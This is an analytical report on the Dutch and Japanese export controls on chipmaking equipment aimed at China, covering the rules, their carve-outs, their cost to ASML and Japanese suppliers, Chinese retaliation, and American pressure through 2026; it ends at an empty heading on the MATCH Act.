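The government published the rules in the official gazette on 30 June, as the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). From 1 September, nobody could export the following equipment from the Netherlands without a licence:

- immersion DUV machines above a set precision;
- EUV pellicles, which are thin films that keep dust off the mask, and the machines that make them;
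- atomic layer deposition machines for the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches;
- epitaxy machines, which grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium;
- plasma machines that fill gaps less than 25 nanometres wide between metal wires with insulating material.

The order also covered specially designed parts, software and technology for this equipment. The last three kinds of machine are deposition tools, so the order affected a second large company, ASM International, as Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* reported.

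For lithography, the order's authors kept the Wassenaar limit of 45 nanometres but lowered k₁ in the formula from 0.35 to 0.25. For the Lumen, the imaginary immersion machine that escaped the Wassenaar list, the formula then gives:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The Lumen now falls within the limit. A dry machine using the same light does not, because its numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, which keeps its result at about 48 nanometres or higher. The new value of k₁ therefore separated immersion machines from dry ones. The Dutch evidently either were not persuaded by Dylan Patel's argument that factories could also make fine patterns with dry machines, or did not think it mattered enough.

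An immersion machine needed a licence only if its overlay was also 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in aligning a new pattern with one the same machine has already printed. Multiple patterning depends on accurate alignment, so this condition limited the licence requirement to the machines best suited to it.

ASML's NXT:2000i and all its later immersion models met both conditions. Its older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, did not need a Dutch licence. ASML had predicted this division in March, before the government had told it what "most advanced" meant. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), the company took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later machines, which it already called "critical immersion". Schreinemacher had written that the government was working closely with industry on the rules, which may be why the licence requirement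 started at the same model as ASML's own product category.

ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) repeated that the company expected no material effect on its finances. One reason it gave was that its long-term forecasts relied mainly on worldwide demand, not on where its customers were. The Dutch government also expected a modest effect. It forecast 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards, and noted that the rules applied to a small part of each company's product range.

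In its explanation of the order, the government relied mainly on the military uses of advanced chips. It wrote that uncontrolled exports of the machines had "implications for public security interests, including international peace and stability" (translation by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2023). It also referred, more vaguely, to other long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies, but it did not mention technological leadership. This may be because Article 9 allows controls for public security, and an order openly meant to protect a commercial lead would have been harder to defend in court.

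### Japan's 23 items

Yasutoshi Nishimura, the METI minister, announced Japan's plan on 31 March and opened it to public comment. METI issued the final version on 23 May, and it took effect on 23 July, six weeks before the Dutch order did. The ministry acted under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, amending the ordinance that specifies which goods and technologies need an export licence.

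The amendment added 23 items. The table below groups them as in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), an overview by CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises exporters on security controls.

| Stage | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines for cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium layers; epitaxy machines |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion DUV machines; coating and developing machines for EUV; EUV pellicles |
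| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Etching | 3 | Machines for three-dimensional structures or deep, narrow holes |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Machines that remove voids from thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

Japan's list was longer than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make machines for more stages of production. At least five of the six types of equipment on the Dutch list seem to have a counterpart on the Japanese one. The Dutch numbering also suggests a shared source. Its deposition entries skip from 3B001.d.12 to 3B001.d.19, as if officials had started with a longer list and kept only the items that Dutch companies made. No government has confirmed that such a list existed.

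In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), Nishimura said that Japan's measure was "not intended to keep step with, or follow suit with" the American rules and had different contents. The news agency Jiji Press, however, reported in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) that Japan had fallen into step with the United States. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Japan wrote different rules but did so after Washington had asked for restrictions.

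A journalist pointed out that China took about 30 per cent of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment and asked the minister, Nishimura, what effect he expected the rules to have. Nishimura answered that they covered only very advanced machines, that they were "not an export ban but a control", and that the ministry understood the overall effect on Japanese companies to be limited. He gave no figure and relied on what companies had told his officials. The companies could judge which of their products the list covered, but not how often the ministry would refuse a licence, so his prediction depended on a licensing policy that he did not describe in detail.

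### What each carve-out preserved

Some of the carve-outs follow from the wording of the rules, and others came from decisions about particular licences.

**Older immersion machines.** Leaving out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i preserved ASML's sales to Chinese factories that make less advanced chips. ASML had said in March that older immersion machines served such customers well. Schreinemacher gave a similar reason in April, when Derk Jan Eppink, a member of parliament, asked whether she might restrict more common technology too. She replied that the government wanted to avoid unnecessary disruption to its supply chains, but would consider more controls if such exports proved a security risk (Eppink and Schreinemacher 2023, in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). The exemption also weakened security, because although the overlay limit meant that selling the most accurate machines to Chinese factories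 required a licence, a factory willing to accept more defective chips could still attempt multiple patterning with an older one. The Dutch government began requiring its own licence for both models in September 2024, according to ASML (2024).

The order contained no grace period after 1 September, but officials gave ASML licences to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later models until the end of the year. This preserved contracts ASML had already signed and gave Chinese customers four more months to take delivery. In a statement quoted by China Daily (2023), the company said it was unlikely to receive licences for "domestic Chinese customers" from 1 January 2024. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that, shortly before that date, the government had revoked part of a licence for two of the newest models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected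 a small number of customers in China. The order allowed the minister to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy, so ASML could lose permission for deliveries that had already been approved.

Both governments reviewed sales case by case and could approve any of them, including sales to China. Eppink asked Schreinemacher whether a clear dividing line would be better and whether each licence would become a kind of international horse-trading. She said it would not, and that the risk differed between transactions even when the goods went to the same country. Case-by-case review preserved the government's discretion but made the rules hard for outsiders to judge. Bits&Chips wrote that everyone expected the Dutch to refuse applications for Chinese customers, although the order contained no such policy.

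The published figures give little indication of whether the Dutch government refused any licences under the new order in 2023. Its *Dutch Export Policy on Strategic Goods in 2023* lists 14 refusals for dual-use goods that year, worth €16.7 million in total. A new advanced immersion lithography machine costs several times that total, so the government had probably not yet formally refused to license one. It does not publish details of refusals because these could reveal what its intelligence services know.

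**Servicing.** Neither country explicitly exempted servicing. The Dutch order required licences for specially designed parts, software and technology for the listed machines, but not for parts that fitted only older ones. ASML could therefore keep many of the machines already in Chinese factories running, and officials could license parts for the newer ones. They seem to have issued such licences, because in September 2024 members of parliament asked whether the government planned to stop renewing them for ASML machines that Chinese companies had already bought, according to the trade minister's reply (Klever, 2024).

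It is less clear how the 2023 Dutch order applied to technicians. Schreinemacher told Eppink that Dutch staff would always have to help set up a machine and that this required export licences. But the order rested only on rules for exporting goods and technology until an amendment added the Strategic Services Act in April 2025, according to Staatscourant (2025). A repair that used no new Dutch parts or controlled information may therefore have fallen outside the original order. Japan's amendment also covered programs designed for the listed machines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* (2023). CISTEC's list has no separate entry for spare parts.

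**Foreign-owned factories in China.** Unlike the American rules, neither the Dutch nor the Japanese list distinguished South Korean and Taiwanese companies' factories in China from Chinese-owned ones. Officials could make the distinction when reviewing applications, since Dutch exporters had to name the end user. ASML's reference to "domestic Chinese customers" suggests that the Dutch meant to treat foreign owners more leniently, but a phrase in a company statement is weak evidence. If they did, the leniency protected investments by companies that were also among ASML's largest customers elsewhere.

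Japan allowed simpler bulk licences, which can cover repeated shipments, for exports to 42 countries and regions. These were the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Exports to about 160 other countries, including China, needed individual licences. CISTEC welcomed the simpler licences in its comments to the ministry, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), because they would protect supplies to partners such as South Korea and Taiwan.

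The Dutch order required a licence for exports outside the EU, even to the United States and Japan, but not for shipments within it. An EU general licence already allowed companies to send many dual-use goods to eight close partners, including these two, but it covered only goods on the EU's list, which did not include the new items. Companies could still apply for a global licence, which covers several customers in several countries. The government forecast only 20 applications a year, which suggests that it expected companies to do this instead of applying for every machine.

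### Why neither government named China

Both governments said their rules applied equally to every country. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) called the order "country-neutral", and a minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that this neutrality followed from EU law. Nishimura said that Japan had no particular country in mind. In practice, both systems could treat China differently from other buyers. Dutch officials considered the destination in each application, and Japan required individual licences for exports to a group of countries that included China.

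In *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, a CSIS commentary from the spring of 2023, Gregory Allen and colleagues noted that neither government had linked its controls to an agreement with the United States. They thought both governments probably wanted to make Chinese retaliation less likely. However, Schreinemacher wrote that talks with unnamed "international partners" had also shown the need for the measures, and Nishimura said that he had exchanged opinions with the Americans and the Dutch.

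Chinese officials treated the rules as aimed at China. Tan Jian, the ambassador in The Hague, told a Dutch newspaper that "China won't just swallow this". Foreign minister Qin Gang reminded his Japanese counterpart that Washington had once held back Japan's chip industry, and urged Japan not to "help a villain do evil". Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) reports that in May the Chinese commerce ministry called the Japanese controls an abuse and demanded that Japan drop them. That summer China also announced export controls on two minerals used in chipmaking, a move Mayer Brown thought might be related to the Dutch order.

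China filed a dispute at the World Trade Organization against the United States alone, but it did so in December 2022, before the Netherlands and Japan had announced any controls. The dispute is therefore not evidence that neutral wording protected them. Nobody knows whether China would have retaliated more severely if their rules had named China.

Neutral wording also kept the Dutch order consistent with EU law, let either government approve or refuse a sale to China without changing the rules, and made it easier to keep talking to Beijing. Schreinemacher (2023) told parliament that trade with China had been worth €73 billion in 2021, and that the Netherlands would continue the dialogue to explain its reasons and remove uncertainty. But companies had to comply with rules whose stated purpose differed from the one they understood. CISTEC saw Japan's measure as part of cooperation among like-minded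 countries and told the ministry that it was somewhat puzzled by the official explanation.

### How the three sets of rules compare

| | United States (October 2022) | Netherlands (September 2023) | Japan (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 11 advanced types, plus a much longer list for fabs making chips beyond set limits | Newer immersion DUV machines; three types of deposition machine; EUV pellicles and the machines that make them | 23 items across six stages of production, including immersion DUV machines |
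| Destinations | China | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with simpler licences for 42 countries and regions |
| Servicing | Limits on parts and on help from US citizens and residents at advanced Chinese fabs | Licences for parts, software and technology for listed machines | Licences for programs designed for listed machines |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs; case by case for foreign-owned ones | Case by case, with no published presumption | Individual review of the risk of military use for China; no published presumption |

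The Dutch adopted only part of the American request on lithography. Washington had reportedly wanted ASML to stop selling immersion machines to China, but the Dutch required licences only for the newer models. Japan may have gone further, since CISTEC's short description of Japan's rule on immersion machines mentions no overlay limit, but Japan also had much less of this market to lose.

Japan adopted more of the American request on backfilling than the Netherlands did. CISTEC calculated that one of Japan's 11 deposition items covered at least 95 per cent of the equipment on the new American deposition list. The other ten covered machines that were not on that list. The Dutch list included three types of deposition machine, which limited ASM International's chance to replace American suppliers of those types. In both countries, the lists' success in preventing backfilling still depended on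 how many licences officials refused.

Neither ally copied the American controls that depended on what a factory made. A Japanese or Dutch company could generally sell a Chinese fab making 14-nanometre chips any machine its own government had not listed, while an American competitor needed a licence even for ordinary equipment. Dutch officials could require a licence for an unlisted machine if they had information that the buyer would use it for certain military purposes, but not solely because of the chips a factory made. CISTEC preferred Japan's approach because a list was clearer and saved exporters the work of finding out what chips each customer produced.

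The Dutch and Japanese rules also left out the American limits on what citizens and residents could do for Chinese chipmakers, and neither government published a presumption of denial. After the Dutch published their order, Bits&Chips relayed a Reuters report that Washington was not satisfied with it.

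## 2023 to 2026: what the controls cost

ASML's machine sales to China roughly tripled in 2023, the year the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, and rose again in 2024. Tokyo Electron was earning more than 40 per cent of its revenue in China at the end of 2024. The controls therefore cost the two countries revenue only if their companies would have sold even more without them.

### Sales to China

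The two common measures of ASML's sales are system sales, which cover machines, and total sales, which also include servicing, spare parts and upgrades for machines that customers already own. ASML (2025) breaks down its total sales by country in its accounts, but newspapers usually quote China's share of system sales.

| Year | System sales to China | Share of system sales | Total sales to China | Share of total sales |
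|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about €2bn | 15% | – | – |
| 2023 | €6.4bn | 29% | €7.3bn | 26% |
| 2024 | €8.9bn | 41% | €10.2bn | 36% |
| 2025 | €8.1bn | 33% | €9.5bn | 29% |
| 2026 (forecast) | about €7bn | about 20% | about €9bn | about 20% |

The system shares for 2022 and 2023 come from Counterpoint Research's *ASML Records Highest Ever Revenue in 2023*, and those for 2024 and 2025 from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026). The amounts for 2023 to 2025 are these shares multiplied by ASML's worldwide system sales. The 2022 amount is a rougher estimate, based on Counterpoint's statement that revenue from shipments to China tripled in 2023.

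Some articles put China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at 29 per cent and others at 33 per cent. Both are correct, because the first is a share of total sales and the second a share of system sales. The share of total sales is lower because China accounted for only about 18 per cent of servicing and upgrades, probably because Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, which bring in much of that income. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) mixes the two measures. It gives China's share of revenue as 29 per cent in 2023, 36 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, but the first and last figures are shares of system sales and the middle one is a share of total sales. This makes the fall in 2025 look like three percentage points, when it was seven or eight, depending on the measure.

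Accounts also differ on the share of sales that ASML expects from China in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) gives about 20 per cent of system sales, while International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) gives 20 per cent of total sales. The difference matters little, because both imply similar sales to China. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, so 20 per cent of the total is about €8.9 billion. The system-sales figure implies about €8.6 billion, assuming that systems make up the same share of total sales, and China the same share of servicing sales, as in 2025.

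Either way, ASML's revenue from China would fall by at most about a tenth in 2026, even though China's share would drop from 29 to 20 per cent. The share is falling mainly because sales elsewhere are growing quickly. In 2025, ASML's sales to Taiwan nearly doubled to €8.3 billion as factories there expanded to meet demand for AI chips.

The Japanese evidence is thinner. China accounted for 34.3 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales in January to March 2025, down 8.4 percentage points from the previous quarter, according to the company's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The company said this was because it had delivered some machines earlier than planned and investment by newer Chinese customers had passed its peak. Its total sales still reached a record ¥2.44 trillion in the year to March 2026, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

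Kokusai Electric, a smaller Japanese maker of deposition machines, did worse, and its revenue and profit fell that year. Quartr's *Kokusai Electric (6525) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) attributes part of the decline to a "normalization" of sales to Chinese memory-chip makers. That word suggests the end of an unusual boom more than a loss of licences. These two companies do not represent the whole industry, and Nikon may have fared differently because Japan's list covered its immersion machines.

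### Why sales rose

Many of the machines that reached China in 2023 were ordered before the controls. In October 2023, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the quarter's Chinese sales came from orders placed in 2022 and even 2021 (AFP, 2023). ASML has said it "underserved" China before 2022 and built up a large backlog there, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

Weak demand in other countries then helped ASML work through the backlog. China's share of sales reached 46 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, which Reuters (2023) attributed partly to weaker demand elsewhere. ASML can build only a limited number of machines, so when other customers wanted fewer, it could presumably deliver to Chinese customers who had been waiting. This part of the surge would probably have happened without any controls.

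Reuters also described a rush by Chinese customers, who had good reason to hurry because ASML had Dutch licences to ship its newer immersion machines only until the end of 2023. TrendForce (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Chinese chipmakers were still buying less-advanced equipment after that deadline because they expected further American-led restrictions. In Japan, Tokyo Electron expected a soft half-year from April 2025 because customers had brought purchases forward, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2025 earnings summary*.

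This kind of stockpiling moves sales from later years into earlier ones, so the controls at first look cheaper than they are, and later more expensive.

If stockpiling were the main explanation, though, sales to China should have dropped sharply by now. ASML kept expecting them to. In July 2025 it forecast that China would provide around 25 per cent of that year's revenue, but China provided more. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said it expected its Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026, and Dassen told investors they would return to "more reasonable business", according to the Taipei Times. The forecast a year later implied a much smaller fall. Chinese customers may have wanted more machines for new factories than ASML realised. They may also have started stockpiling again, since the MATCH Act, the American bill of April 2026, gave them a new reason to buy early.

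The third cause was demand for machines that Chinese customers could still buy. Counterpoint attributes the 2023 increase to mature chips and somewhat more advanced "mid-critical" ones. In January 2024 Dassen expected Chinese demand for older equipment to remain "very, very solid", and in October 2026 he was still citing new Chinese factories for mainstream processors and memory.

ASML's accounts give an idea of how much these older machines were worth. Chinese customers must have bought at least about €5.5 billion of immersion machines in 2025. The table shows €8.1 billion of sales to China that year, which cannot include EUV machines because China is barred from buying them. ASML's worldwide sales of dry DUV, krypton fluoride, i-line and inspection machines were about €2.6 billion, so even if China had bought them all, the rest must have been immersion machines. The same calculation gives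 a minimum of €2.6 billion for 2023 and €5.1 billion for 2024.

China therefore bought more than half, by value, of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2025. ASML had not expected any licences after 2023 for the NXT:2000i and later models, so most of the machines China bought were presumably the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the original Dutch order did not cover.

### Sales forgone

The sales ASML lost because of the controls can only be estimated, since nobody can observe what it would have sold without them. In January 2024, ASML expected American and Dutch restrictions to reduce its potential sales to China that year by 10 to 15 per cent (Sterling, 2024, *ASML expects US, Dutch export rules to hit China sales by 10-15%*). The restrictions affected sales of newer immersion machines to any Chinese customer and of older immersion machines to "a handful of fabs".

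The forecast is ambiguous, because the lost 10 to 15 per cent could be a share of several different totals. Global Times (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, describes it as a share of China sales without saying for which year. If ASML meant its 2023 system sales to China, the calculation is simple:

10 to 15% of €6.4bn ≈ €0.6bn to €1.0bn

If it meant the sales it could have made in 2024, then actual sales were only 85 to 90 per cent of the potential. The loss is actual sales multiplied by r ÷ (1 − r), where r is the share lost:

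- at 10 per cent, €8.9bn × 0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ €1.0bn
- at 15 per cent, €8.9bn × 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ €1.6bn

Using total sales to China instead of system sales raises this range to between €1.1 billion and €1.8 billion.

The middle range, €1.0 billion to €1.6 billion, seems the most reasonable, because Sterling's wording refers to potential sales and Dassen was talking about licences for machines. This range may still be too high. Sales to China grew far more in 2024 than ASML expected, and if the extra demand was mostly for older machines, the number of blocked newer ones would not have grown with it. Before the controls, CEPA estimated a similar loss, of up to $1.9 billion.

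Lost sales of €1.0 billion to €1.6 billion equal 4 to 6 per cent of ASML's total sales in 2024. At the company's average gross margin of 51 per cent, they would have reduced its gross profit by about €0.5 billion to €0.8 billion, compared with the €14.5 billion it actually earned. The lost sales equal only around 0.2 per cent of the Netherlands' annual goods exports, and are much less than the €5 billion or more that China spent on ASML's immersion machines in 2024.

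Applying the same percentages to 2025 and 2026 gives a three-year total of roughly €2.6 billion to €4.2 billion, against about €105 billion in total sales. This estimate is much weaker because ASML's forecast covered only 2024. The US restricted more Chinese factories in December 2024, which could have raised the losses. ASML (2024) said any effect on 2025 would fall within its existing sales forecast.

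Several things could move the true cost away from these estimates.

ASML's forecast combined the effects of Dutch and American restrictions. In October 2023 the United States restricted sales of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to certain advanced Chinese fabs, although the Dutch did not yet require a licence for either model. Some of the loss therefore came from American law and would have happened whatever the Dutch government did. ASML did not say how much. The Netherlands chose to accept a cost smaller than the total, unless one assumes that Washington would have blocked the newer machines as well.

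**Other buyers.** ASML may be able to sell a machine to another buyer if it cannot sell it to China. This was harder in 2024 and 2025. Demand for mainstream chips outside China remained weak in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. By October 2026, however, the company expected demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed everything it planned to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If ASML can sell every immersion machine it makes, a refused licence for China changes the customer and the delivery date but may cost the company almost nothing.

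The forecast also leaves out EUV machines, which could be the largest loss. The main EUV models sold for an average of about €237 million each in 2025, so Chinese orders for only five a year would have been worth about €1.2 billion. But this loss stems from the licence that expired in 2019, so attributing it to the 2023 controls would count an earlier concession twice. The net loss might also be smaller, because ASML might have had to deliver fewer EUV machines to other customers to fill Chinese orders.

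ASML's other statements to investors support a low estimate. In its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), ASML expected the new American rules to change how its sales were divided between regions but to have no material effect on its outlook for 2023, 2025 or 2030. The company had some reason to reassure shareholders, although a listed company also takes a legal risk if it hides a large loss from them. Its later results are consistent with that outlook. It has forecast sales of €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030 and expects to reach the bottom of that range in 2026.

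The same calculation isn't possible for Japan because no Japanese company has published a comparable forecast of lost Chinese sales. METI's minister said in 2023 that the overall effect would be limited, and Tokyo Electron's record year is consistent with that. But Tokyo Electron could still have lost orders, and Japan's longer list covered many kinds of machines that other companies make.

### Faster Chinese development

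The controls also risk creating a competitor, which annual sales figures do not include. If Chinese companies learn to build the machines they cannot import, ASML and its Japanese counterparts could lose business that no government has restricted, first in China and later elsewhere.

The sales at stake are large compared with those forgone so far. China bought €9.5 billion of machines and services from ASML in 2025. If Chinese suppliers took a tenth of that business, ASML would lose about €1 billion in sales a year. That is as much as the low end of the estimate for 2024, and the loss might continue long after governments lifted the controls.

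Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "still pretty low" in October 2026. He said people had been discussing a Chinese rival for 25 years. He accepted that companies without access to ASML's machines would have "a lot more motivation" to develop their own, but insisted they had a very long way to go. His predecessor, Peter Wennink, had predicted in January 2023 that China would eventually succeed.

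The two statements are compatible, since one concerns the next few years and the other has no time frame. But each also suited its audience. Wennink was trying to persuade politicians not to impose controls, and stressing the danger of Chinese competition helped his case. Fouquet was speaking to investors, who would rather hear that the danger is small.

The independent evidence is mixed. China's almost unchanged share of the lithography market supports Fouquet's view, while its EUV prototype supports Wennink's, though it is far from a machine that can run all day in a factory. Deposition, etching and cleaning are easier markets to enter than lithography, and Chinese firms such as Naura and AMEC already sell machines for some of these steps. Japanese companies may therefore face serious Chinese competition well before ASML does.

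It is also hard to say how much of this development the 2023 controls caused. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and had wanted to replace foreign equipment for years before the Dutch and Japanese rules. The controls gave Chinese fabs a stronger reason to try domestic machines, including unproven ones, but also made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get foreign parts. Most of the new motivation probably came from the American restrictions, which were wider and would have existed anyway. The Dutch and Japanese governments added to it by showing Chinese buyers that suppliers in other countries might cut them off too.

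ASML has not cut its research spending, which was one feared long-term effect of the controls. The company spent about €4.0 billion on research and development in 2023, €4.3 billion in 2024 and €4.7 billion in 2025. This is weak evidence about what losing the Chinese market would do, because ASML never lost it.

### Chinese retaliation

China took several measures that hurt Dutch or Japanese companies between 2023 and 2026. Each had a different trigger, and only the first was probably a response to the equipment controls.

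On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its order, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from 1 August. Both are used in specialised chips, and China produces nearly all of the world's gallium. It cited national security and did not name a target. The timing suggests a connection with the Dutch order and with the Japanese rules that were about to take effect, but China was also responding to the much broader American controls of October 2022. It is reasonable to attribute the measure partly to the Dutch and Japanese controls, but nobody can say how much they contributed.

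The measure was also mild. Exports of the two minerals almost stopped briefly, then resumed as Chinese officials granted licences. In December 2024 China banned their export altogether, but only to the United States, one day after Washington had issued new chip restrictions. China may have held back against the Netherlands partly because its factories were buying so much from ASML, and serious retaliation against the company would have put those deliveries at risk.

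The Nexperia dispute did more immediate damage but had a different origin. Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, that makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power over the company's major decisions. It said it had found serious failings in how Nexperia was run and feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. A few days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company packages most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of chips. In November, China began to allow exports again and the Dutch government suspended its order.

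American export rules were also part of the background to this dispute. On 29 September 2025 Washington had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them, which brought in Nexperia through its Chinese owner, Wingtech. But China blocked exports in response to the Dutch intervention in Nexperia, so the cost of that block should be attributed to the intervention rather than to the controls on lithography and deposition machines.

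Japan's dispute with China was about Taiwan. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to use force to help an ally. China responded by advising its citizens not to travel to Japan and halting imports of Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users, and to anyone else whose use of them would strengthen Japan's military. China's commerce ministry tied the ban to Takaichi's remarks.

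The next day China opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking. The timing suggests that Taiwan was the trigger, since Japan's equipment controls had been in force for more than two years and China had responded to them mainly with protests and demands that Japan withdraw them. But this is the Chinese measure most closely related to the controls, and resentment over them may have led officials to pick a chip material.

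## October 2023 to December 2026: further American requests and growing resistance

On 17 October 2023, less than seven weeks after the Dutch order took effect, the US Commerce Department revised its chip rules and claimed authority over ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the two older immersion models that the Dutch had left off their list. The United States made more requests over the next eighteen months, and the Dutch government met most of them by issuing its own rules. It resisted openly in 2026, when Congress proposed a law that would dictate how it used those rules.

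### The two older machines

The Commerce Department extended its controls to the two models by lowering the de minimis threshold. For immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, it cut the threshold from 25 per cent to zero when the buyer was a Chinese fab making advanced chips. Suppose the Lumen, the imaginary Dutch machine, has an overlay of 2 nanometres. Dutch law allowed its export to Shanghai without a licence, because only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less needed one. But American law now required a licence to export it to a Shanghai fab making advanced chips, even if controlled American parts made up just 1 per cent of the machine's value.

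The zero threshold did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. In 2022 Washington had reportedly threatened to apply American law unless its allies acted. This time it applied the law first, and would stop applying it once the Dutch adopted a similar control.

The next request concerned the newer immersion machines, which ASML still had Dutch licences to ship until the end of 2023. Bloomberg reported on 1 January 2024 that American officials had asked ASML to cancel some of these shipments before that deadline. According to its unnamed sources, Jake Sullivan had called the Dutch government, which told the Americans to speak to ASML directly. ASML said in a statement that the Dutch government had revoked part of a licence. Both accounts could be true if the government first left the matter to the company and then stepped in. The concession was small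 because few machines were involved, but the government had cut short a transition period that it had itself granted.

### Servicing

During 2024 American officials turned their attention to the servicing of machines already in Chinese fabs. Dutch and Japanese companies could still do this work at advanced fabs, which American companies no longer could. Alan Estevez of the Commerce Department said in March that the United States was pressing its allies to stop servicing key equipment.

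In July Bloomberg reported that American officials had backed the request by telling allies that the US might use the foreign direct product rule if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. The sources were again unnamed, but the report is the clearest evidence that Washington threatened Japan as well as the Netherlands.

That September, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had also repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to Chinese minerals needed to make cars. The government therefore had to weigh the interests of carmakers, a much larger industry than chipmaking equipment.

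For two years, neither country granted the general American request to end servicing, though officials may have refused particular service licences without telling the public. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from June 2026, found that both still let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, including types they could no longer sell there. Some of those fabs were known to make advanced chips.

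### The Dutch take over the licences

In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licence to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said that technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting such machines. ASML therefore applied to The Hague instead of Washington for its licences.

*Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, cites this as proof that American pressure works, because the Dutch aligned their rules after the United States required licences for two Dutch machines. A good deal of evidence supports that view. The Dutch had chosen to exempt both models a year earlier. Their new rule also covered more sales than the American one, since it required a licence for every destination outside the EU, not only for advanced Chinese fabs.

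But Dutch officials, who answered to the Dutch parliament, now decided which sales went ahead. They could approve the sale of a machine to a Chinese customer they judged harmless even if American officials disagreed, and they could approve parts and software that Washington would have refused.

ASML's later sales suggest that the Dutch government approved a great many exports. China bought at least about €5.5 billion of immersion machines in 2025, when nearly all of them needed a Dutch licence. These sales are limited evidence of Dutch independence from Washington, because many of the buyers were probably making older chips in fabs that the American rule had never covered. A licence for a fab that Washington wanted to cut off would show that the Dutch used their authority differently, but the government does not publish its licensing decisions.

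With the takeover, the Dutch therefore accepted that the machines should be controlled but took back national authority over individual sales.

### An exemption for allies, and inspection tools

On 2 December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. It exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption rewarded the Dutch and Japanese governments for their 2023 controls and gave them a reason to keep those controls.

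Six weeks later the Dutch government announced that it would require licences for more measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April 2025. It described the affected group of products as very limited, and ASML expected no additional effect on its business. The April amendment also gave officials clearer power over technicians' work, but ChinaTalk's account of continued servicing shows that they did not use it to impose a general ban.

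| Date | American request or rule | Pressure or exemption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i at advanced Chinese fabs | American law applied until the Dutch controlled the machines | Dutch licence requirement in September 2024 |
| Late 2023 | Stop some shipments before the January deadline | Reported call from Sullivan | The Dutch revoked part of a licence |
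| 2024 | Stop servicing advanced machines in China | Reported threat to use the foreign direct product rule | No general ban in either country |
| December 2024 | Wider controls on equipment, including foreign machines | Exemption for shipments from the Netherlands and Japan | Dutch controls on more inspection tools in April 2025 |

The requests then slowed. ChinaTalk notes that the Trump administration had made no substantive update to the chip controls since December 2024 and had considered loosening some of them. Members of Congress who wanted stricter rules began writing their own.

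### How the MATCH Act would work

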